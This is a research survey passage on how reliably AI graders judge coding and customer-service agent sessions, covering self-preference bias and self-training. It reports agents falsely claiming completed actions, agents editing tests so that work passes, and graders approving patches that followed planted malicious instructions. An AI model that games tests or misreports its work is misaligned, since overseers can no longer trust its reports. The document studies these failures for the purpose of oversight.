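Newer graders are stricter on these trajectories. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 of them, 32% of which were successful. Its text-writing graders had a precision of 77% to 89%, but they accepted only 35% to 65% of the successes. Kev-4B, a decision model that the paper tests as a replacement for them, accepted 88.0% of the successes with a precision of 65.3%. The paper used fewer kinds of task than the original test, so the numbers are not directly comparable. All the graders were good at detecting when an agent repeated itself but poor at detecting unwanted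 side effects, which is worrying for coding agents because editing a test is roughly this kind of side effect.

The strongest result comes from Wang and colleagues' benchmark of phone tasks, where the best grader was right 90.9% of the time. The benchmark has 931 trajectories with human labels, 53% of them successful. The annotators agreed on 88.4% of their initial labels and settled the rest by discussion, so the benchmark has limited room to measure a more accurate grader.

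Graders do much worse when failed attempts look plausible. The table compares the web tasks with the file-based tasks in *SkillTV-Bench* and with Li's main experiment, which covers patches by 35 coding agents for 250 real software issues. The developers' tests determined whether each patch worked, and the graders saw the issue and the patch but not those tests. The false acceptance rates for *SkillTV-Bench* follow from its published precision and recall, and those for code are medians across agents.

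| Task | Grader | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | GPT-4o | 83% | 5–18%, depending on the agent |
| File-based tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 79% |
| File-based tasks | GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% |
| Code patches | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 66% |
| Code patches | GPT-5 mini | 87% | 66% |
| Code patches | GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 40% |

GPT-5.2 accepted failed file-based sessions slightly more often than successful ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. *SkillTV-Bench* is deliberately hard because it keeps only tasks that agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The code results matter more for the running example. A grader can catch an agent that edited only the test by reading the file changes, but a patch that changes the right function in the wrong way is much harder to reject without running anything.

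Some of these false acceptances may be correct patches that the tests wrongly failed. Li showed GPT-5.5 the maintainers' own fix and had it re-examine a sample. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that at least two graders had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered GPT-6 Sol's average false acceptance rate only from 36.7% to 34.3%, though the adjustment relies on GPT-5.5's judgement.

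A grader can also apply a different standard from the one that determined the labels. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful customer-service conversations in Li's test. The simulated company's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the official result depends only on the final state of the database. One of the two agents broke this rule constantly, and almost a third of the grader's rejections of that agent's successes cited it. The grader's instructions included checking whether the agent followed the policy, so these rejections were arguably right by that standard. This strictness led the grader to rank the weaker agent above the stronger one on retail tasks.

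High agreement with people doesn't always mean that a grader is right, either. To check its graders, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, gave three experts exactly the information the model had. This fairly measures whether people and the model judge the same evidence alike, but a person who saw only the closing message and the last test output would pass the billing session too.

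Li's most troubling finding for a system that keeps learning is that graders accept the failures of better agents more often. On the same issues, the false acceptance rate for the stronger half of the 35 agents was 21 to 26 points higher than for the weaker half. A later check on eight configurations of a different coding agent found the same pattern. The study compared different public agents, so it doesn't show what happens as one agent trains, but it gives a reason not to assume that a grader's error rate will stay constant as the agent improves.

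### Overconfidence about success

Models tend to grade their own work too highly. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large coding problems. The same model wrote each patch and then estimated the chance that it worked. When estimating, it could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reviewing the patch |
|---|---|---|
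| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. This is a larger problem than a constant excess, which a developer could correct by lowering every estimate. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable on 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch leads the model to judge whether the code looks reasonable instead of how hard the task is.

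Doubts that arose during the work did little to predict failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

Asking the model to find bugs before giving its estimate helped more. In one case, a patch added a new identifier to a list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response and gave the patch 25%, and it did fail. Across the study, the share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so they were no better at separating the two. The other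 two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches, but again the sample was too small to be conclusive.

Agents also make confident claims while they work. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents real AI research problems, describes one that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. In Advani's customer-service data, 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action it hadn't. The rate ranged across models from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned in writing that the action must have worked instead of checking. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. This fits a general pattern in which claims are more reliable when someone else can test them, though the comparison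 rests on a single type of task.

### How many accepted sessions are real successes

A grader's error rates don't tell a developer how clean the accepted sessions will be. That also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Take 1,000 sessions and a grader that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures (invented rates):

| | If 40% succeed | If 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 360 | 90 |
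| Failures accepted | 180 | 270 |
| All accepted sessions | 540 | 360 |
| Share of accepted sessions that succeeded | 67% | 25% |

The grader is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many failures that the 30% it accepts outnumber the real successes. This is a particular problem for self-improvement, because an agent usually fails at the tasks where it most needs to improve.

The assumption that the grader accepts only 30% of failures is also optimistic. The median for Gemini 3.5 Flash on code patches is 66%. At that rate, if 40% of all sessions succeeded, the grader would accept 756 sessions, and only 48% of those would be real successes.

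In this example, rejections are much more reliable than acceptances. At a 40% success rate, the original grader rejects 460 sessions, of which 420 (91%) really failed. At a 10% success rate, 98% of the sessions it rejects really failed. A system like ReasoningBank, which learns strategies from sessions labeled as successes and pitfalls from sessions labeled as failures, would therefore have more reason to trust the failure labels.

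### Correcting the average with a small checked sample

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true success rate. The accepted sessions consist of real successes that the grader accepted and failures that it accepted by mistake. With p for the true success rate, t for the share of successes accepted and f for the share of failures accepted:

accepted rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

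Solving for p gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (accepted rate − f) / (t − f)

To estimate t and f, someone has to check whether each session in a sample actually succeeded. Suppose the sample contains 40 successes, of which the grader accepted 36, and 60 failures, of which it accepted 18. Then t is 0.90 and f is 0.30. If the grader accepted 54% of the sessions in the full log, the true success rate is (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40.

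This requires some outside labels, which the method was meant to avoid, although checking 100 sessions takes far less work than checking 1,000. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate. If the grader had accepted 22 of the 60 failures instead of 18, the estimate would drop from 40% to about 33%. The formula divides by the difference between t and f, so the estimate becomes less stable as they get closer together, and it would be useless for a grader like GPT-5.2 on the file-based tasks.

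If the checked sessions are a random sample of the same log, the developer can use their success rate and skip the correction formula. Adding the grader's verdicts may not help much. When Li compared pairs of coding agents on 80 checked tasks, the verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%. The correction is more tempting when the developer already has error rates from an earlier round and wants to avoid new checks.

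Reusing old error rates is risky, however. Suppose training leaves the agent's success rate at 40% but makes its failures more convincing, so that the grader now accepts 40% of them instead of 30%. The accepted rate rises from 54% to 60%. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, a false gain of ten points, compared with six points without the correction. Li found the same effect on real patches. Correcting a new version's results with the previous version's error rates made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error in the measured difference grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

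Even with accurate error rates, the formula corrects only the average. The developer can use it to estimate that about 180 of the 540 accepted sessions were failures, but not to identify which ones, so the agent could still learn from the billing session.

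## Whether models favour their own work

The error rates in the last section come mostly from graders that read other models' work. A model may grade its own work more leniently. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is, partly because they have used the same name for different measurements.

### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. The excess also has to be larger than it would be for equally good work by another model, since a lenient grader overrates everyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turn this into a measurement. Their grader sees two answers to a question and gives a probability of voting for each. They keep only the questions on which the grader's own answer was the worse one. Then they replace that answer with another model's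 answer that also lost to the same rival, and repeat the vote:

self-preference = average of [ P(vote for its own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer) ]

If the grader votes for its own losing answers 50% of the time and for other models' losing answers 45% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points.

A model may often choose its own answers because they are better, not because it favours them. If its answers are better in 70 of 100 comparisons and it chooses them in exactly those 70, it has graded perfectly. It may also be a weak grader. A model that got a question wrong often can't recognise the right answer either, so it may choose its own wrong answer about half the time, just as it would choose another model's.

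Errors that affect both the model's writing and its grading are harder to tell apart from favouritism. Suppose the billing agent repairs the function this time, but treats every fourth year as a leap year and so gives 29 days to February 2100. If the model has learned that mistaken rule, it will apply the rule both when writing the function and when grading the session, so the session will pass. The model would also pass a human programmer's function with the same fault, so it isn't favouring its own work, and hiding who wrote the function wouldn't change the grade.

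A developer can distinguish self-preference from a shared belief by comparing how often the grader accepts its own faulty functions with how often it accepts other authors' functions that contain the same fault. If it accepts 60% of both, the shared belief is enough to explain the result. If it accepts 75% of its own and 60% of the others, the extra 15 percentage points are self-preference.

### Whether another model makes different mistakes

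Having a different model grade the session may not help if it comes from the same family, because it has often learned from similar data and may have learned the same mistaken rule. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

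Using a grader from another provider may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same provider. This conflicts with the earlier result, but the tasks differed. The earlier study had models answer exam questions, while the later one had them judge which of two outputs was better, which is closer to grading.

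*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how much independent evidence a panel of nine graders provides. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A panel can therefore unanimously pass the leap-year error even if none of its members wrote the code.

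### Early findings and better controls

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence that models favour their own work. In tests on news summaries, models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own output and tended to prefer it. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

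In the same year, Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Pride and Prejudice*, found that the bias grew during self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output. They saw this in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. One way it can happen is that each revision fixes what the model notices and leaves what it doesn't. Suppose a draft deserves 6 out of 10 and the model gives it 6.5. After several revisions, the model might give it 8.5 when it deserves only 6.5, so the excess has grown from half a point to two points. (These scores are invented.)

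A model that writes better answers should choose its own more often, and early tests often didn't allow for this. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for it by taking the share of comparisons in which a grader chose its own answer and subtracting the share in which a panel of three unrelated models chose that answer. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose Qwen's 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Qwen would have looked biased if compared only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time when judging the same pairs.

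Small models scored much worse on this measure. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen overrated itself by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion version by 2.1. However, a model that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons, guessing alone would produce a score of 42 points.

### The January 2026 check

Roytburg and colleagues designed their swap of losing answers to remove this effect. They reran four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the apparent bias also appeared when the grader judged another model's losing answer, which left 10.4% of the measured bias. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

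The results behind the average vary widely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own losing answers 62% of the time, and 19 points of that remained after the control. This result is based on only 50 questions. In the news-summary rerun, GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries 47% to 49% of the time. After the control, its score was about −18 points on one set of articles and −23 on the other, so it chose other models' losing summaries more often than its own.

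Larger models tended to show more remaining bias, whereas Chen and colleagues had found less bias in larger models. Both findings can be true because a large model guesses less, which lowers the 2025 score, while the 2026 test covers only questions that the model answered badly.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the grader. The results were similar but noisier, so shared mistaken beliefs don't seem to explain the remaining bias. The 89.6% still matters to a developer because those votes also went to the worse answer, and an agent that learns from them learns from failures whether or not its grader favoured its own work.

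### Rubrics and equal-quality answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own work when they grade against a rubric instead of giving an overall verdict. They used 12 models as both authors and graders, with criteria that a program could verify. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

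For simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two models were clearly above 1. The ratios varied far more for code, where the grader had to decide whether a program would pass a particular test. GPT-5's ratio was 20, GPT-oss-120B's was 6, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and Qwen3-235B's was 0.8.

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it judged 97% of all criteria correctly and rarely passed other models' failures. Its own mistakes may also be harder to catch, because it writes better programs than most of the other models. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, but both estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

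This control doesn't remove errors that GPT-5 makes both when writing code and when judging it. GPT-5 presumably judged its code correct when writing it, and would tend to misjudge the same case on rereading. Another model's program may fail because of a mistake that GPT-5 doesn't make. A large part of the ratio of 20 could therefore come from these repeated errors rather than favouritism.

The same study used medical conversations to test less objective criteria, with the majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points out of 100, after the study adjusted for its general leniency. The evidence that models favour others from their own family is weaker here, because two larger Gemma models gave Gemma-4B an extra 3 and 4 points, but the unrelated Qwen-30B gave it almost 5.

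Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested how models choose between two answers of similar quality. Two outside models scored answers to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They counted how often each of 20 models chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

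Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. But the baseline averages over many authors' styles, so it can't separate a model's preference for its own work from a preference for the style it writes in.

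### A test with verifiable fixes

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, June 2026) tested whether a model resists a correct fix to its own draft. The study used 85 drafts by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each draft broke an instruction that a program could check, and the program confirmed that one small edit fixed it. Each model judged the edit to its own draft in the conversation where it had written the draft, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

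Models rejected 15.3% of the correct edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test found no sign of self-preference. It could still have missed a modest effect, because the outside models differed greatly in strictness. They rejected 8.8% of the edits to one author's drafts and 43.6% of the edits to another's. The task is also easier than grading a session, because the author is given a fix, whereas a model that grades the billing session has to find the fault first.

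### Models grading their own agent actions

Most of this evidence concerns single answers, and *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) criticises earlier work for testing only fixed pairs of answers. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate agent actions, including code patches and emails that leaked confidential documents. Each model rated an action both in the conversation where the model had produced it and in a new conversation where the same action appeared in the user's message.

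Every model was more lenient towards its own turn in at least some tests. On patches for real software issues, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the original conversation, mainly because it rated failing patches higher. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

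These figures may not hold for harder tasks. On the larger coding problems that Kaddour and colleagues used, models could barely distinguish their own good patches from bad ones.

Telling a model that it wrote the action had little effect. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found something similar in a cybersecurity exercise, where putting a grader's own name on another model's plan changed the plan's score by 0.0 on average. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, the bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action and the action appeared in its own turn. A developer creates these conditions by asking the agent at the end of the billing session whether it did a good job. Giving the log to the same model in a new conversation avoids them, although a model that is wrong about leap years will still be wrong about them there.

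*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides data for further tests on agents. Grader models criticised individual steps in customer-service and coding sessions, some produced by models from their own family and some by models from another, and human annotators checked the criticisms. The annotators reviewed only steps that a grader had flagged, so the data can't be used to find faults that every grader missed.

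### Why the results differ

The studies differ first in what they control for. The table shows which alternative explanations each comparison removes.

| Study | Deserved preference | Weak grading | Shared mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Removed | Left in | Left in |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Removed | Removed | Removed in a follow-up check |
| Pombal and colleagues | Removed | Mostly removed | Left in |
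| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Mostly removed | Removed | Left in |
| Guey and Bougault | Removed | Left in | Left in |
| Khullar and colleagues | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Khullar and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, because they have the same model rate the same action in two conversations. But this measures only the effect of where the action appears. If a model rates actions in its own style higher by the same amount in both conversations, the comparison won't detect it.

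Self-preference also depends on the task. Pombal and colleagues found more of it when a grader compared two answers directly than when it marked answers against criteria. In Roytburg and colleagues' reruns, more bias remained after the control on translation, instruction following and truthfulness than on maths and code, although the MMLU questions were an exception.

An objective criterion also has to be one that the grader can check. Whether a text contains a comma and whether a program passes a test both have definite answers, but the grader can see a comma and has to work out what a program will do. This difference probably explains much of the gap between ratios near 1 and a ratio of 20. In the billing session, the grader can check "the test file is unchanged" directly if it can see the file changes. It has to work out whether "the function handles every date correctly" is true, which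 leaves much more room for favouritism and mistaken beliefs.

### Remedies

Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent improvement from larger reasoning budgets, and Roytburg and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before the verdict increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues had more success with a structured prompt. The grader picks the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that wins on most of them is chosen. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three averaged much less.

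Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style to remove stylistic clues, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's excess self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting an agent's log is riskier, because a small change to a command or an error message could destroy evidence that the grader needs. Chen and colleagues also found that training two models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, but this could lead them to share more mistaken beliefs.

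A more direct approach changes the grader's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern of activations that distinguishes fair votes from unjustified votes for the grader's own work. They added this pattern, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model graded. Their grader was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's.

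Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified self-votes, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified self-votes and 20% to 50% of the correct votes for the other model. With 100 votes of each kind, the least disruptive of the three would correct 97 verdicts and spoil 97 others. Fine-tuning the grader reversed only 49% of the unjustified self-votes, but it also reversed only 11% of the justified self-votes and 8% of the correct votes for the other model. With the same 100 votes of each kind, that would be a net gain of 30 correct verdicts. These results cover one small model on one task.

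Panels of graders also help. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and the vote was at least as accurate as its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among graders that tend to make the same errors. This makes a panel's confidence more realistic, but it can't supply the right answer when every member is wrong. For example, if they all treat 2100 as a leap year, the developer needs a calendar or a test that includes that date to catch the error.

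## What a model can and cannot learn from its own judgement

A calendar can settle the leap-year question because it contains a fact that the graders lack. The same thought leads to a sceptical argument about self-grades in general:

1. A model computes a self-grade from the log and from what it already knows.
2. Processing data adds no information about the world.
3. So training on self-grades cannot teach the model a fact that is neither in the log nor in its present knowledge.

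The claim about how a model computes a self-grade holds for a grader that only reads the log. A grader that also checks a calendar or reruns the original test gets new information, so its verdict depends on more than the log.

The claim about processing is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, in bits. If W is some fact about the world, D is everything in the log and the model's weights, and G is a grade that depends on D alone, then

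I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

Suppose the billing company dates its invoices by one of two rules, and nothing in the log or the weights makes either rule more likely. Then D contains no information about the rule, so G contains none either. Training on the sessions that the model accepts could make the agent follow one rule every time, but there would be a 50% chance that it's the wrong one.

The reasoning is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to.

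### What the argument leaves open

Training may improve a model's ability without giving it new information. Similarly, the clues in a sudoku determine its solution, but finding that solution still takes work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) answer the sceptical objection in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* by describing self-improvement as "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". On this view, a model has knowledge that it can't easily use, and training makes that knowledge more accessible. For example, a model might correctly say that February 2100 has 28 days but still write a function that returns 29. It could catch the mistake on rereading the function, and training on the corrected version could prevent the mistake next time.

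The argument is also consistent with an agent becoming more reliable at tasks it can already do. An agent that repairs the function in 40% of its attempts could learn to repair it nearly every time if it can correctly judge which attempts are good.

The log is also a source of new facts. The code of a company's billing module, the text of an error and a user's message may all be new to a model that finished training before the company wrote its software. The agent can learn these facts from the log, using its own judgement only to select and interpret them.

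### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain by selecting among its own attempts. Their generation-verification gap is the rise in expected quality when a grader's verdicts reweight the model's outputs:

gap = expected quality after reweighting − expected quality before

Reweighting multiplies the probability of each output by a weight based on its grade, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the simplest version, accepted outputs get a weight of 1 and rejected outputs get 0.

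Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts at one task. With the invented grader from the earlier example, 67% of the accepted attempts are successes, a gap of 27 points. The gap is positive whenever the grader accepts successes at a higher rate than failures, so even a poor grader can provide a useful signal. If training reproduced the accepted behaviour with a loss of 5 points, the agent's success rate would rise to 62%.

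The gain from selecting good attempts has to be measured among attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half. With a perfect grader, the success rate would be 50% across all sessions and 100% across accepted ones. But the gap within each task would be zero, because no task has both good and bad attempts to choose between. Training on the accepted sessions would mostly teach the agent what it already does. Ordinary logs usually contain one attempt per request, so their accepted sessions can make the possible gain look larger than it is.

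Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the same model check them. Almost no checking method helped the smallest models on maths problems. With suitable methods, larger models closed more of the distance between their current score and a perfect one.

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished four-by-four sudoku is much easier than filling one in, yet Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had gaps close to zero on these puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of them, and selecting answers by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%.

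The gap also shrank when a fixed grader checked the work of a more capable model, whose errors were harder to detect. This agrees with Li's later finding that graders more often accept failed work when it comes from better coding agents.

### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. They had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact should have trouble both stating it and checking it.

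In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

These results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues gave the model an answer to check, whereas Song and colleagues had it check answers it had written. If a model would recognise the correct answer but never writes it, it has no correct answer of its own to accept. A session log can help because a user or a document may supply the answer.

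A model may also fail to reject out-of-date facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training data with a new one, the models switched to the new answer but accepted both as correct. If the billing company changed its rule from payment dates to invoice dates, a retrained agent might write correct code but still approve old sessions that used payment dates.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues use the term sharpening for training that shifts a model towards the responses it rates most highly. The rating, called a self-reward, comes only from the model. In their mathematical analysis, the self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

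It may seem odd that a model has to be trained to give its own most probable response. But a model picks one token at a time, and a likely first choice can lead away from the most likely whole. Suppose the billing agent opens the test file with probability 0.6 and the file with the function with probability 0.4. After opening the test file, it makes one of five different edits, each with probability 0.2. After opening the function, it makes the correct repair with probability 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

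| Whole session | Probability |
|---|---|
| Open the test file and make one particular edit | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Open the function and repair it correctly | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

An agent that always took the most probable next action would open the test file every time. Random sampling would produce the correct repair in 36% of sessions. A fully sharpened agent would make the correct repair every time, because the session containing that repair is the most probable whole session.

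Now suppose that after opening the test file the agent makes the same edit 90% of the time. That session has a probability of 0.54, so sharpening would teach the agent to edit the test every time. Training is mathematically guaranteed to approach the responses with the highest self-reward, but how good those responses are depends on how well the model's confidence tracks quality.

The simplest method samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes the model on it. This works only if the original model gives enough probability to good responses, a condition called coverage. If the agent finds a good repair in 40% of attempts, eight attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one. If it finds one in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is only 0.8%. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the need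 for coverage. But this exploration still searches for responses that the model rates highly, so it doesn't supply missing facts.

They also tested the idea by sampling 50 responses to each question and choosing the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved performance in the cases they tried.

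### The self-correction dispute

These gains seem to conflict with a well-known earlier result. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. Accuracy can fall even if a model fixes a higher share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right, and the model fixes 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains six correct answers and loses seven.

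Developers have since begun to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and these models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, began to reflect on its own work without examples of such reasoning to imitate. It learned to do this from checked outcomes, which are information from outside the model.

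*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models reliably corrected many of them within the same response. Even models not trained for long reasoning did this, which suggests that reasoning training strengthens an existing ability.

A model may notice an inserted error more easily than one of its own. It might never have made the inserted error itself, but if it has learned a wrong rule about leap years, an answer that follows that rule will look correct when the model checks it. Earlier doubts about whether models can judge their own work also still apply to harder agent tasks, as the coding results of Kaddour and colleagues show.

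### Training on agreement or confidence alone

Training a model only on its own judgement is a stricter test of the sceptical argument. Most of this research uses maths problems with short answers. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Confidence rewards instead favour responses in which the model's token predictions were confident. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the token probabilities are from a uniform distribution.

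Suppose a model answers the question about February 2100 eight times, giving 29 days five times and 28 three times. Each 29 earns a reward of 1 and each 28 earns 0. Many of these studies use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The average reward is 0.625, so the wrong answers score +0.375 and the right ones −0.625, before any rescaling. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely.

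*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of repeating this training when the majority answer never changes. In an idealised version, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant factor. With a factor of 2, the probability of answering 29 would rise from 62.5% to 77%, 87% and 93% over three rounds. Real updates also raise this probability, but by less.

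The researchers also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether or not it was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on many problems nevertheless produces large gains at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy matched that from training on the true answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) tested a wider range of models and found lasting gains from majority votes only in Qwen models that specialised in maths.

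The table shows where the gains stopped. A step is one update of the weights.

| Study | Model and reward | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | 17,398 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority vote, most stable settings | About 17,000 | Collapse at around 1,000 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority vote | 32 or 128 | No collapse in 600 steps |
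| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B on science, majority vote | 1,024 | Temporary gains, then collapse after 500 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | All tested models, self-certainty | 1,024 | Collapse |

A model can collapse because it can earn a perfect majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, the model eventually wrote nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the problem. Training on a small set of problems may avoid this because it changes the model's behaviour on only a few problems. With 512 problems, the model trained by He and colleagues collapsed in all three runs.

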